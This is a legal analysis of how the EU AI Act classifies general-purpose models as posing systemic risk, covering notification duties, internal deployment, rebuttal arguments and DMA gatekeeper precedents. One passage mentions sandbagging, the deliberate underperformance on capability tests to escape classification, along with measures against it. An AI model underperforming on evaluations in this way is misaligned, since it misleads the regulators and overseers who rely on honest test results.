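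For now, a provider below 10^25 FLOP can rely on the Commission's statement that it doesn't expect a notification, and a fine for following that advice would be hard to defend. The Court of Justice could still adopt the literal reading. A provider whose tests show that its model equals the best available could notify anyway. This would take little paperwork, but the provider would be voluntarily accepting the heavier duties.

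The modification trigger goes beyond the Act, because Article 51(2) contains no presumption for modified models. This usually makes no difference. A modified model's total compute includes the training of the weights it builds on, so if the original took more than 10^25 FLOP, the modified model did too. The trigger matters when the Commission has designated a model below that threshold. Suppose the designated model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and another company uses 2.1 × 10^24 to modify it. The total is 8.1 × 10^24, still below the threshold, but under the guidelines the second company becomes a provider and must notify. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that providers below the threshold need not notify unless it has designated their own model.

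### Notice before a model is on the market

In the timetable above, the company had to notify the Commission before training began. It had not yet placed the model on the market, so it was not the model's provider under Article 3(3). The definition in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release from the Act. A company could therefore argue that it need not notify the Commission until it releases the model.

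On that argument, the future tense in Article 52(1) would matter only for a model that is already on the market and will pass the threshold through further training. The argument also conflicts with recital 112, in which the legislators expected notifications to help the AI Office anticipate the placing of models on the market. The Commission's reading is stronger, even though the definitions do not fit it neatly, because a specific rule on advance notice makes sense only if it applies to someone who is about to become a provider.

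The Commission's statements still leave some doubt about which unreleased models the duty covers. According to its general FAQ, providers must notify "when developing" a model with systemic risk, but the FAQ also describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". The second description is easier to reconcile with the Act. If a company trains a model only to study training methods and has no plan to release it, the AI Office has no placing on the market to anticipate.

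This makes the company's intention important, and that intention can change. A company might keep a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP as a research prototype, decide on Monday 6 September 2027 to sell it in the EU, and release it two days later. If the two weeks run from the decision, the company has until 20 September to notify the Commission, twelve days after the release. The words "without delay" should prevent this in most cases. A company that normally sells its largest models would also find it hard to convince the Commission that it had no plans to sell this one.

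Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview raised the question in practice. In April 2026 the company chose not to release the model publicly because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and worked with a group of technology and security companies, called Project Glasswing, to fix them. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, had little doubt that the model would count as a systemic-risk model. The firm was less sure that the Act applied to the model yet, and thought Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for research, testing and development before release.

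The Commission could answer that a model can be placed on the market without a public release. Its examples of placing on the market include offering access through an online interface and copying the model onto a customer's own infrastructure. If a partner received the model on the EU market in the course of Anthropic's business, the exemption would be hard to defend. And if Anthropic planned an EU release when it trained the model, the duty to notify would have arisen during that planning, whatever the company later decided about access.

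### Models used only inside a company

Even if a model never leaves the company that made it, the European Commission regards it as being on the market if something the company supplies to outsiders depends on the model, or if the model's use affects people's rights in the EU. In its FAQ, the Commission says this is so "at least" in these cases, so other cases may also count.

A provider could contest this interpretation in court because the Act's definition is narrower. Article 3(10) defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the Union market, and a company that runs its own model does not supply it to anyone. The Commission's two cases mirror a sentence in recital 97, which exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect anyone's rights. The Commission infers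 that a model outside this exemption is on the market, which is a reasonable reading of what the legislators meant.

On the Commission's reading, a company that uses an unreleased model to screen job applicants in the EU has placed it on the market, because the screening affects the applicants' rights. The same probably applies to a company that trains a very large parent model, keeps it in-house and sells only a smaller student distilled from it. The company could not have produced the student without the parent, so the parent arguably serves a process essential for providing a product. If training the parent took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the company would have to notify the Commission of the parent itself, which would close part of the distillation gap.

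Research on future models is harder to classify. An AI company might use its best unreleased model only to design and train the next one. Customers can use the company's current products without that model, which suggests that it isn't essential to those products, although it may be essential to the next one. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats the Act's coverage of internal use as an open question. It finds possible grounds for coverage in Article 2(1), which defines the Act's scope, and possible objections in the exemptions for research.

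One of those exemptions, in Article 2(6), covers models that a company has developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A company that also plans to sell the model can't easily claim this exemption. Many models reach customers after a period of internal use. Pistillo notes, for example, that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Developers of such models must already notify the Commission because they plan to release them. The doubt therefore mainly concerns models that a company never intends to release. These could include some of the models that most need oversight, since the Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.

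## What can a provider argue against the classification?

In its guidelines, the European Commission recognises two kinds of argument that a company can file with its notification. The capability argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the compute used to train it. The risk argument is that the model has those capabilities but still presents no systemic risk. The capability argument has a realistic chance of success if the model is clearly less capable than the best ones. The Commission has left very little room for the risk argument, mainly because it refuses to take safeguards into account.

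A company whose model does only one thing has a better argument, and it doesn't depend on Article 52. Only general-purpose AI models can be classified as having systemic risk, so the speech-to-text model from the first section would be excluded even at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The argument is weaker for coding models. In its April 2025 draft, the European Commission gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that might not count as general-purpose, because coding is a narrow set of tasks, but it dropped the example from the July text.

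### The wording of Article 52

Article 52(2), as the European Commission reproduces it, lets a provider present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics", "although it meets that requirement". The requirement is to have high-impact capabilities (Article 51(1)(a)). Taken literally, this wording means that a provider relying on Article 52(2) has already accepted that its model has these capabilities and can argue only that it presents no systemic risks.

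The Commission reads the provision more broadly and, relying on the nearly circular definitions, also accepts the argument that a model lacks high-impact capabilities. This reading is sensible because Article 52 gives the provider no other opportunity to contest the presumption.

"Exceptionally" may only record the legislators' expectation that few rebuttals will succeed, or it may be a condition that requires the provider to also show how its model differs from others trained with similar compute. This distinction matters more as the best models improve while the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. A model can then be above the threshold and far behind the best models, but ordinary for its training compute. If "exceptionally" is a condition, the provider can't rely on a weakness shared by every model trained with similar compute.

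The words "specific characteristics" restrict the provider to facts about the model. The provider therefore can't rely on general criticism of compute thresholds, its own small size or the usefulness of its product. Architecture, training data and the kinds of input and output clearly qualify. It is doubtful whether customer numbers do, because they depend on how the provider sells the model, although Annex XIII lets the Commission consider user numbers when the Commission itself designates a model.

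Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject a provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated "and" the provider was not able to demonstrate the absence of systemic risk. A provider whose careful evidence falls short of proof might claim that only the second condition is met. The Commission has a good reply, because Article 52(2) requires arguments substantiated well enough "to demonstrate" that there is no systemic risk, so arguments that fail to demonstrate this aren't sufficiently substantiated either.

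### The burden of proof and the word "manifestly"

The European Commission places the burden of producing evidence on the provider. Orrick lists this among the points on which the July text goes further than the April draft. It fits Article 52(3), which requires the provider to demonstrate that its model does not present systemic risks, rather than requiring the Commission to prove that it does, so the classification stands if the evidence is inconclusive.

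It is less clear how convincing the evidence has to be. In paragraph 37 of the July text, the Commission says it will assess whether a provider making the capability argument has presented sufficiently substantiated arguments "manifestly calling into question this presumption". The word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52. It echoes the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, where the courts have already had to interpret it.

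Suppose a provider's model is well behind the leading models on four benchmarks and level with them on two, and experts disagree about which benchmarks matter. Under Article 52 alone, the Commission would have to weigh this evidence and might side with the provider. If the doubt has to be manifest, the Commission could reject the arguments simply because experts reasonably disagree, so this requirement most disadvantages providers with good but complicated cases.

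In one respect, though, paragraph 37 is easier for providers to satisfy than the Act, because it takes less evidence to call a presumption into question than to demonstrate the opposite. A provider might satisfy paragraph 37 by making it obvious that compute is a poor guide to its model's abilities, without proving exactly where the model ranks. Article 52(3), read literally, requires a demonstration.

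Paragraph 37 covers only the capability argument, so a provider making the risk argument has to meet the standard in the Act. The guidelines also can't add conditions to the Act, so a provider whose arguments were rejected only because they weren't "manifest" could argue before the Court of Justice that the Commission had applied a test that isn't in Article 52.

### Evidence that the model lacks high-impact capabilities

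The European Commission expects providers to include what they know, at the time of notification, about the capabilities the model has or will have, including actual or forecast benchmark results. It also strongly advises them to describe the model's architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, how they selected and processed the data, their training techniques, the types of input and output, and the expected tool use and context length.

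These details help the Commission to judge whether the scores reflect everything the model can do. A model may do badly on a programming test when it has to answer in one go, and much better when it can run its code and correct the errors. A score without tools would then understate what customers will get. Context length also matters, because a model that can read an entire code repository can take on work that a model with a short context can't.

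Because the notification usually comes before training, many providers will have only forecasts. They can produce these with a scaling analysis, which means training smaller models, measuring them and extending the trend. In the simplest version, the score rises by a fixed number of points each time compute grows tenfold:

S(C) = S(C₀) + k × log₁₀(C / C₀)

where

- S(C) is the forecast score of a model trained with C FLOP;
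- S(C₀) is the measured score of a smaller model trained with C₀ FLOP;
- k is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute.

If a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP scores 28% and k is 14, the forecast for 2 × 10^25 FLOP is 42%. The method has some empirical support. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) cites research in which three underlying factors explained 97% of the variation in models' capabilities, and a measure built from such factors rose with the logarithm of compute. But it also calls predicting capabilities from scaling laws "still elusive" and notes that the quality of training data can make a great difference.

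A study by Hobbhahn and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre proposes a way to judge a model from its benchmark results. An evaluator runs the model on a varied set of tests, combines the scores using weights from a statistical analysis of many models, and compares the total with that of a reference model. If the model does poorly on individual tests, the evaluator stops early and doesn't run the rest. Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the method on more than 30 models with four benchmarks. The Commission's guidelines contain no such formula, but a provider could organise its evidence this way.

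The result depends heavily on the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, as an example and left the actual choice to the authority. A model might beat GPT-4o in late 2026 and still be far behind the best models at that time. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, which would reduce this problem.

In April 2025, the European Commission considered benchmarks "too immature" to provide reliable criteria for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. It can still reasonably ask for benchmark results in a rebuttal, where its staff examine one model closely and can discount a bad test. But a provider can expect the Commission to raise the same doubts about any benchmark that favours the provider.

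*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unnamed industry respondent's reply to the April draft, called capability evaluations the best measure and asked for them as an optional alternative to compute thresholds. It also conceded that benchmarks offer little legal certainty, because strong models soon approach the maximum score, new tests keep replacing old ones and evaluators lack a standard method. The closest option the Act currently gives a provider above the threshold is the capability argument.

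A company preparing a rebuttal also has an unusual reason to want low scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore list measures against "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance on tests, and recommend a detailed standard procedure if providers are to assess themselves. The Commission can also compare a rebuttal with what the company tells customers and investors. A company that advertises its model as a match for the best will struggle to argue the opposite to the Commission.

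### The moving comparison

Since the standard for high-impact capabilities isn't fixed, the European Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP starts with a stronger case than one whose model used 10^26. The provider is at a disadvantage because the Commission learns from other companies' notifications how much compute their models used, while the provider often has to guess.

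The date of the comparison can also hurt the provider. If a company notifies in January and releases the model in September, the Commission compares the capabilities the model is expected to have in September with those of the best models in January. Competitors will probably have improved by September, so the new model will be further behind them than it was in the comparison.

Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how many models count as "the most advanced". Most providers just above the threshold have a good case if the group consists of the two or three best models, but few do if it includes every model that companies still regard as competitive.

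It is also unclear whether a model has to trail the most advanced models in every capability. The draft Code of Practice raised a similar problem by treating a modified model as no riskier than the original only if it scored no higher on all general benchmarks. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines* proposed requiring this for only a majority of the relevant categories, among them scientific reasoning, long-context reasoning, autonomous tool use and software engineering. A provider making the capability argument would want the same majority rule.

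The Commission has a reason to resist a majority rule, because a model with mediocre averages may equal the best in one dangerous field. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues along these lines that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein research model trained with only 10^24 FLOP, because the model makes certain steps towards biological harm easier. The paper concerns designation, but the Commission could use the same reasoning against a provider that relies on averages. However, the Commission plans to assess whether the model as a whole is "amongst the most advanced models", which favours judging overall performance over performance in a single field.

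In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to the moving standard itself, describing a "moving target problem" in which new releases push an older model out of the top group although its risks and uses haven't changed. They add that if progress stalls, it becomes hard to say which models are the most advanced. These criticisms are fair, but they apply more to the definition in Article 3(64) than to the Commission's reading of it.

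### Conceding the capabilities but denying the risk

The risk argument works only if a model can have high-impact capabilities without presenting systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats any model presumed to have high-impact capabilities as presenting systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues disagree, arguing that these capabilities are necessary but not sufficient because Article 3(65) also requires a significant impact and the potential to spread at scale across the value chain. The European Commission accepts that models with these capabilities "typically" present systemic risks and that there may be exceptions. Its position follows from Article 52(2), which explicitly describes such an exception.

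Hacker and colleagues give "near-perfect guardrails" as a reason why one of the most advanced models might not present systemic risk. In paragraph 40 of the July text, however, the Commission considers existing or planned mitigations unsuitable as grounds for leaving the class. In effect, it assesses the risk before safeguards rather than the remaining risk that Hacker and colleagues consider. The provider may use mitigations to fulfil its duties under Article 55, but the model stays classified.

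The Commission's position has good practical reasons behind it. If a company could leave the class because of its safeguards, it would no longer have a duty to maintain them. Safeguards can also fail in ways the company doesn't foresee when it notifies the Commission. Users find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone who obtains the weights can train the refusals away. And because every large developer has some safeguards or can promise them, the Commission would have to judge each model's safety before deciding whether the duty to assess safety applied.

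The legal case for excluding safeguards is weaker. Article 52(2) refers to a model that "does not present" systemic risks and doesn't limit this to risks before mitigation. As Hacker and colleagues note, Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and an effective safeguard reduces the probability. The Commission could also deal with abandoned safeguards without excluding all safeguards from the start. It already requires a provider to notify again if the facts behind an accepted rebuttal change substantially, and it could treat removing a safeguard as such a change. But it would then have to check the safeguards continuously, which is much of what Article 55 already provides for.

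The exclusion of mitigations is most convincing for safeguards that a company adds around a finished model, such as filters on its answers or limits on who may use it, because these are barely "characteristics" of the model. Training decisions are harder to classify. Suppose a company removes advanced virology from the training data, so the model knows little about dangerous viruses. If the company calls this a mitigation, the Commission would disregard it. But the company could also call it data curation, which the Commission explicitly wants to hear about when it assesses capabilities. The second description gives the company a better argument, which it would need to support with tests showing that the model lacks the knowledge. The same argument wouldn't work for a model trained to refuse virology questions, because that model still has the knowledge.

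Without safeguards, a provider has to find its argument in the definition of systemic risk. It could start with the requirement that the risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings:

- If the whole category of risk has to be new, almost nothing qualifies, because older models can already support cyberattacks or disinformation.
- If the level of risk has to be significantly higher than with less advanced models, many risks qualify.
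- If the risk only has to come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share them, ordinary text generation could be enough.

They would prefer the broadest reading but conclude that the reading based on the level of risk prevails. This reading fits recital 110, which describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities, and the Commission's view of high-impact capabilities. Under it, a provider could argue that its model, though among the most advanced overall, does not make cyberattacks, weapons development and other serious harms any easier than weaker models do.

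*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) supports the premise that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk. It proposes testing for specific harms as well as general ability. This argument also helps the Commission, because a model with unremarkable general scores may still be good at something dangerous. Safety benchmarks suit a rebuttal only if they measure what the model is able to do. AILuminate, which Vanschoren mentions, tests whether a model resists requests for dangerous or illegal output. A good result may reflect refusals, which the Commission would treat as a mitigation.

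Limited distribution is probably a weak argument against the classification, though it does reduce some risks. Suppose a company sells an advanced model to only 20 hospitals and gives no access to developers who want to build on it. One of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, considers risks that become relevant when many people use a model, such as those from its biases. Selling to only 20 hospitals would largely avoid these risks. But under Article 3(65), foreseeable harm to health or security is enough even without wide reach, and one customer could cause it. The company could also open up access the following week. The Commission would probably see the restriction as a mitigation, or at least as a business decision rather than a characteristic of the model.

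The definition also requires a significant impact on the Union market. A provider could read this narrowly and argue that harm to personal dignity, for example, isn't an economic effect. Hacker and colleagues reject the narrow reading because the Act mentions fundamental rights as a source of market impact, although they admit that the wording isn't conclusive. The argument wouldn't help with a major cyberattack, which would disrupt the market even on the narrow reading.

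A low level of specific risk is therefore the most promising ground, but the evidence for it mostly shows that the model is worse than its most advanced competitors at certain dangerous tasks, which is very close to the capability argument. A provider relying on this ground should present the same tests under both arguments, because the Commission may accept that the model lacks the relevant capabilities even if it won't accept that a highly capable model is harmless.

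### A worked example

Suppose a company decides on 19 October 2026 to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and files its notification and rebuttal on 2 November. It has already trained two smaller models with the same methods and uses the formula above to forecast the new model's scores. The figures below are invented, and all measured scores date from October 2026.

| Test | Company's model at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, measured | Company's model at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, measured | New model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, forecast | Best competing model, measured |
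|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 50% | 62% | 74% | 94% |
| Software engineering | 14% | 28% | 42% | 86% |
| Long tasks with tools | 2% | 10% | 18% | 70% |

The new model's average would be about 45%, against 83% for the best competitor. In software engineering, the company's score rises 14 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so at that rate it would need about 1,400 times the planned compute to reach 86%. The company should test with tools switched on, add tests of skill in cyberattacks and dangerous biology, include results for several other leading models, and have an independent laboratory repeat the measurements. It should also point out that the model's compute is only twice the threshold.

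The Commission's best reply is that the model is not exceptional. If it performs as the company's own trend predicts, the company is really objecting that the 10^25 FLOP threshold is too low, which only a delegated act can change. The Commission could add that the forecast assumes the company's methods will stay the same. The leading developers evidently get far more from their training, and the company might soon adopt better methods. The science score is also close enough to raise doubts about whether the gap is manifest, as it is supposed to be.

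The company has the stronger argument about exceptions, at least under the guidelines. The Commission has promised to assess whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, and a model can fail that test without being unusual for its size. The possibility of better methods is a more serious objection, but the company can answer it by describing its training plan in detail and accepting that it would have to notify again if the plan changed substantially. With gaps this large on two of the three tests, the company should succeed if the dangerous-skills tests show nothing alarming. If those tests show that the model matches the best models at cyberattacks, the company would fail despite the average of 45%.

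The company would find it much harder to argue against the classification of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, because the forecast would extend two tenfold steps beyond the largest model it has measured, which doubles any error in the gain per step. The same trend predicts scores of 86% in science, 56% in software engineering and 26% on long tasks, for an average of 56%, still clearly behind the best competitor. But if the true gain in software engineering is 20 points per step instead of 14, the software engineering forecast rises by 6 points to 48% for the smaller model and by 12 points to 68% for the larger one.

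The larger model's compute is also 20 times the threshold, which the Commission treats as evidence of capability in itself. It would ask why a company would pay for such a run if it expected a mediocre result. Measured scores from the finished model might address that doubt, but the company has to file before it has them. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines* asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The larger model would still exceed that threshold, but the smaller one would fall below it and avoid the notification and rebuttal process.

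## How have similar arguments fared under the Digital Markets Act?

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a 2022 EU law on large online platforms. Like the AI Act, it presumes that a company belongs in a more strictly regulated class if it meets numerical thresholds, and lets the company argue otherwise. The Commission has been ruling on such arguments since 2023, and the EU courts have reviewed several of its decisions, so the DMA is the closest precedent for a rebuttal under Article 52 of the AI Act.

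The DMA calls the companies in its stricter class "gatekeepers" because other businesses depend on them to reach customers. It covers certain types of service, such as search engines, browsers and social networks. A company is a gatekeeper if it meets three requirements, and the DMA presumes that it meets each one if its figures reach set thresholds.

| Requirement | Figures that create the presumption |
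|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least EUR 7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least EUR 75 billion in the last year, and the same service in at least three member states |
| Its service is an important gateway between businesses and users | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
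| Its position is entrenched and durable | Those user numbers in each of the last three years |

### Article 3(5) beside Article 52

Article 52(2) and (3) of the AI Act resemble Article 3(5) of the DMA so closely that the legislators almost certainly borrowed from it.

| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52(2) and (3) |
|---|---|---|
| What the company files | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments", with its notification | The same |
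| What it concedes | Its figures meet the thresholds | Its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities |
| What it must show | "Exceptionally", it does not meet the three requirements | "Exceptionally", its model presents no systemic risks |
| What it can rely on | The circumstances in which the service operates | The specific characteristics of the model |
| When the Commission can reject the arguments | They do not "manifestly" call the presumptions into question | They are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not demonstrated the absence of systemic risk |
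| What happens to a promising but unproven case | The Commission can open a market investigation | The article provides for nothing further |

The biggest difference is what the company concedes. Under the DMA, a platform admits only that its figures are high enough and can still deny that it is a gatekeeper. On the literal reading of Article 52(2) of the AI Act, an AI provider is like a platform that must admit it is an important gateway and can argue only that this does no harm. The Commission's broader reading removes this difference, so the DMA cases are useful for the capability argument. They are little help with the risk argument, because a company that meets all three DMA requirements has no further ground for escaping designation.

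### TikTok's failed rebuttal

TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the threshold. Its owner, ByteDance, notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and filed a rebuttal. Nine weeks later, the Commission designated ByteDance as a gatekeeper without opening a market investigation. The General Court (2024), whose rulings can be appealed to the Court of Justice, dismissed ByteDance's challenge on 17 July 2024.

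ByteDance argued that a company should only have to raise doubts, or present prima facie evidence, to obtain an investigation. The court held that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" require more. The arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in question. But the court also thought that the Commission would be asking too much if it required conclusive evidence.

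The court was more generous about the kind of evidence a company can use. The Commission can't dismiss an argument that relates directly to one of the presumptions merely because it contains no figures. A recital to the DMA lists suitable evidence, but for the presumption of an entrenched position it mentions only the number of years above the thresholds. The court treated the list as examples, because otherwise no company could ever rebut that presumption. The recital does exclude arguments about market definition and economic efficiency.

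To contest its impact in the EU, ByteDance pointed out that its turnover there was below EUR 7.5 billion and that its market value came mainly from China. The Commission had called the turnover irrelevant because the company exceeded the alternative threshold for market value. The General Court held that this was an error of law, because low turnover can help show, together with other evidence, that a company's high market value doesn't reflect its prospects in the EU. But ByteDance had no other convincing evidence. It could spend money made in China on expanding TikTok in Europe, where the platform was growing fast. The court upheld the decision because the error could not have changed the outcome.

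Most of the dispute concerned whether TikTok was an important gateway. ByteDance relied on multi-homing, the use of several competing services side by side. About 82% of TikTok's users were also on Instagram and 77% on Facebook, which the court considered normal for social networks. In ByteDance's own data, more than 65% of each network's users were also on two others, so if multi-homing were decisive, hardly any social network could be a gatekeeper. ByteDance had also given no figures for how intensively people used each network, and young people in particular spent more time on TikTok than elsewhere. For businesses, it was enough that TikTok was an important channel, even if not their only one, and that they needed a TikTok account to reach people through it.

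ByteDance added that, unlike Meta and Alphabet, it had no ecosystem of connected services. It did not describe how its services relate to each other, although it was best placed to do so. In any case, TikTok had reached about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram within a few years. The court also found that the Commission had been wrong to call ByteDance's advertising figures irrelevant. Again the error made no difference, because the figures gave no information about the many businesses that reach people on TikTok through ordinary videos.

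ByteDance argued that it was a challenger and did not have an entrenched position. Meta and Alphabet had copied TikTok's short-video format in Reels and Shorts, which ByteDance said were growing faster than TikTok. The court replied that a position can be entrenched without being unassailable and that TikTok had kept growing despite the copies.

In court, ByteDance tried to improve its case by comparing TikTok with a larger group of platforms, including YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn. It put TikTok's share of their combined users at between 5% and 10%. The General Court refused to consider the comparison because ByteDance hadn't shown it to the Commission. A company can add such evidence in court only to answer a point in the decision that it had no earlier chance to comment on.

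### The appeal, and Meta's partial success

ByteDance has appealed to the Court of Justice in case C-627/24 P, claiming that the lower court distorted the evidence and misapplied the legal test for a gateway (MLex, *ByteDance's appeal over TikTok’s gatekeeper status published by top EU court*, 2024). At the hearing in May 2026, ByteDance's lawyer again relied on multi-homing, and the Commission's lawyer answered that some groups of users may still depend on TikTok (Foo, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*, 2026).

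On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the Court of Justice to dismiss ByteDance's appeal. The judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases and should rule in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. The court had asked Biondi about only part of the appeal, so his opinion does not cover all of ByteDance's arguments.

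According to the law professor Thibault Schrepel's analysis of the opinion, *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (2026), Biondi keeps the lower court's standard of proof but restates it as requiring arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Biondi calls the lower court's use of the word "exceptionally" unfortunate. He also concludes that the Commission must open an investigation when a company's arguments meet the standard, although Article 3(5) uses only the word "may". Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance judgment. He contrasts the DMA with ordinary competition law, where the authority bears the burden of proof and a company can present new evidence in court.

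Meta had more success than ByteDance. The Commission had rejected Meta's rebuttals for Messenger and for Marketplace, Facebook's classified ads service, without an investigation (General Court, 2026). On 3 June 2026, the court upheld the designation of Messenger. According to the law firm Harneys, the court considered that the Commission didn't have to investigate because Meta's arguments were not strong enough.

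The court annulled Marketplace's designation. PwC's *Digital Markets Act* gives two reasons. The Commission had relied only on data from the previous three years and ignored changes that took effect at the end of July 2023, about five weeks before its decision. It had also explained its classification of the service so poorly that neither Meta nor the court could follow it. The court did not find that Meta had rebutted the presumption. The annulment had little practical effect because the Commission had already removed Marketplace from its list in April 2025.

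### The rebuttals that the Commission accepted

On the day it designated ByteDance, the Commission accepted rebuttals for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser without an investigation. It opened investigations into Apple's iMessage and three Microsoft services: Bing, the Edge browser and Microsoft Advertising. In February 2024 it decided not to designate any of the four.

Microsoft's evidence is the best documented. ByteDance cited the Commission's decision on Bing and Edge in its own case, and the General Court explained how TikTok differed from those services.

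| Service | Share of all activity of its type | Size compared with the leading services | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | 3.6% | One twenty-fifth of Google Search | Not designated, after an investigation |
| Edge | 5.8% | One tenth of Google Chrome | Not designated, after an investigation |
| TikTok | ByteDance filed no figure in time | About half of Facebook and of Instagram | Designated |

ByteDance told the court that Bing's 10% share of desktop searches and Edge's 12% share of its market had been enough to rebut the presumption. But the decision ByteDance cited dates from 5 September 2023, five months before the Commission cleared the two services. At that point, the figures had probably been enough only for the Commission to open an investigation into Microsoft's services.

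The Commission seems to expect stronger arguments before it accepts a rebuttal without an investigation. ByteDance described other decisions in which the Commission distinguished arguments that manifestly call the presumptions into question, which lead to an investigation, from arguments that "clearly and comprehensively" show that a company doesn't meet the requirements. The email services fit the second description if one applies the court's later reasoning about TikTok. A business needs a TikTok account to reach people on TikTok, but it can write to a Gmail address from any email provider, so it hardly depends on Gmail.

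Apple also went to court over iMessage, although the Commission had decided not to designate it. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the General Court ruled the iMessage actions inadmissible and upheld Apple's designation for the App Store and iOS.

### How far the comparison holds for AI models

Microsoft measured its services against the whole market and against the leader, while ByteDance produced its wider comparison only in court. An AI provider should follow Microsoft's example by filing results for several leading models and explaining how it chose the tests. If it leaves out a comparison, it may never get to use it, because Article 52(2) of the AI Act, like the Digital Markets Act, requires arguments to come with the notification.

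The rule on late evidence would be harsher for AI providers. ByteDance had years of user data and didn't file enough of it, but an AI provider often has only forecasts when it notifies. If the finished model performs worse than predicted, a court might refuse to consider the measured scores. The provider could argue that the DMA rule doesn't apply, because the General Court based it partly on the DMA's tight timetable and on a separate regulation that prescribes how companies must present their arguments.

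Providers often don't know how much compute their competitors used, but two qualifications in the ByteDance judgment would help them. The court accepted that a company need not take "excessive or unrealistic steps" to rebut a presumption, and finding out a competitor's trade secrets would surely be such a step. Also, if the Commission rejects a rebuttal because of figures from other companies' confidential notifications, and hadn't let the provider comment on those figures beforehand, the provider could bring new evidence on that point to court.

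The DMA's standard of proof is less certain to apply. The General Court derived it from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly", and only "exceptionally" appears in Article 52 of the AI Act. If the Court of Justice shares Biondi's reservations about how the General Court used "exceptionally", the standard will rest mostly on "manifestly". A provider with mixed benchmark results would then have a better chance than ByteDance had, because it could argue that reasonable doubt warrants a full assessment. The Commission would answer that the provider has to "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, which sounds at least as strict as a high degree of plausibility.

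The AI Act's lack of a market investigation makes this problem worse. Under the DMA, a company that manifestly calls the presumptions into question gets a market investigation, which may still end in designation. The Commission's guidelines use the same test for the capability argument, but Article 52 has no second stage. The Commission could accept a rebuttal as soon as the doubt is manifest, which would make the presumption easier to rebut for an AI model than for a platform. Or it could require full proof at the start, which the General Court considered too much to ask at that stage of the DMA procedure. The arguments for Bing were strong enough to justify a market investigation but apparently not to succeed without one, and Article 52 doesn't obviously provide for such a case.

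The thresholds also measure different things. A platform with 125 million users is very likely to be an important channel to customers, so the court could answer several of ByteDance's arguments by referring back to TikTok's user numbers. Training compute measures only what went into a model. A company can use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model on poor data and get mediocre performance, and benchmark scores are then better evidence of capability than compute. The Commission should therefore give less weight to how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP than it gave to TikTok's user numbers.

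Market value, the DMA's other measure of impact, is a better parallel to training compute. It indicates what a company might achieve in the EU, and the General Court accepted that a company can combine several pieces of evidence to show that it lacks this potential. An AI provider could similarly argue that its compute didn't produce a highly capable model. ByteDance's argument failed because the company had grown rapidly in Europe, and strong benchmark scores would undermine an AI provider's argument in the same way.

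The size comparisons that worked for Bing and Edge are hard to apply to test scores, because a score of 80% doesn't mean twice the ability of 40%. In the worked example from the previous section, the company's model averages 45% and its best competitor 83%. The ratio is a little over half, about the same as TikTok's when it lost, but it doesn't measure how capable the model is relative to its competitor. A provider should therefore explain what the gap means in practice, for example which tasks the best models can complete and its own can't.

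ByteDance pointed to the growth of Reels and Shorts, but this was one of its weakest arguments because TikTok was growing too and the DMA's requirements don't depend on which company is ahead. A similar argument could be an AI provider's best, because whether a model has high-impact capabilities under the AI Act depends on how it compares with other models. A competitor's better model can therefore strengthen the provider's case.

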